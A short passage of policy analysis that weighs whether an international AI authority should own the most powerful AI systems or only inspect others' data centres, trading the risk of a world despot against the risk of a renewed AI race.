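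The risk of despotism also depends greatly on whether the authority owns the most powerful AI or only inspects other people's. If it owned the best systems and banned the rest, whoever controlled the authority would have as much power as the winner of an AI race. Inspectors who visited data centres and reported violations would have much less power, and members with their own AI could resist them if they exceeded their remit. But members could also use that AI to cheat, so inspection protects better against a world despot but leaves a greater risk that the race will start again.
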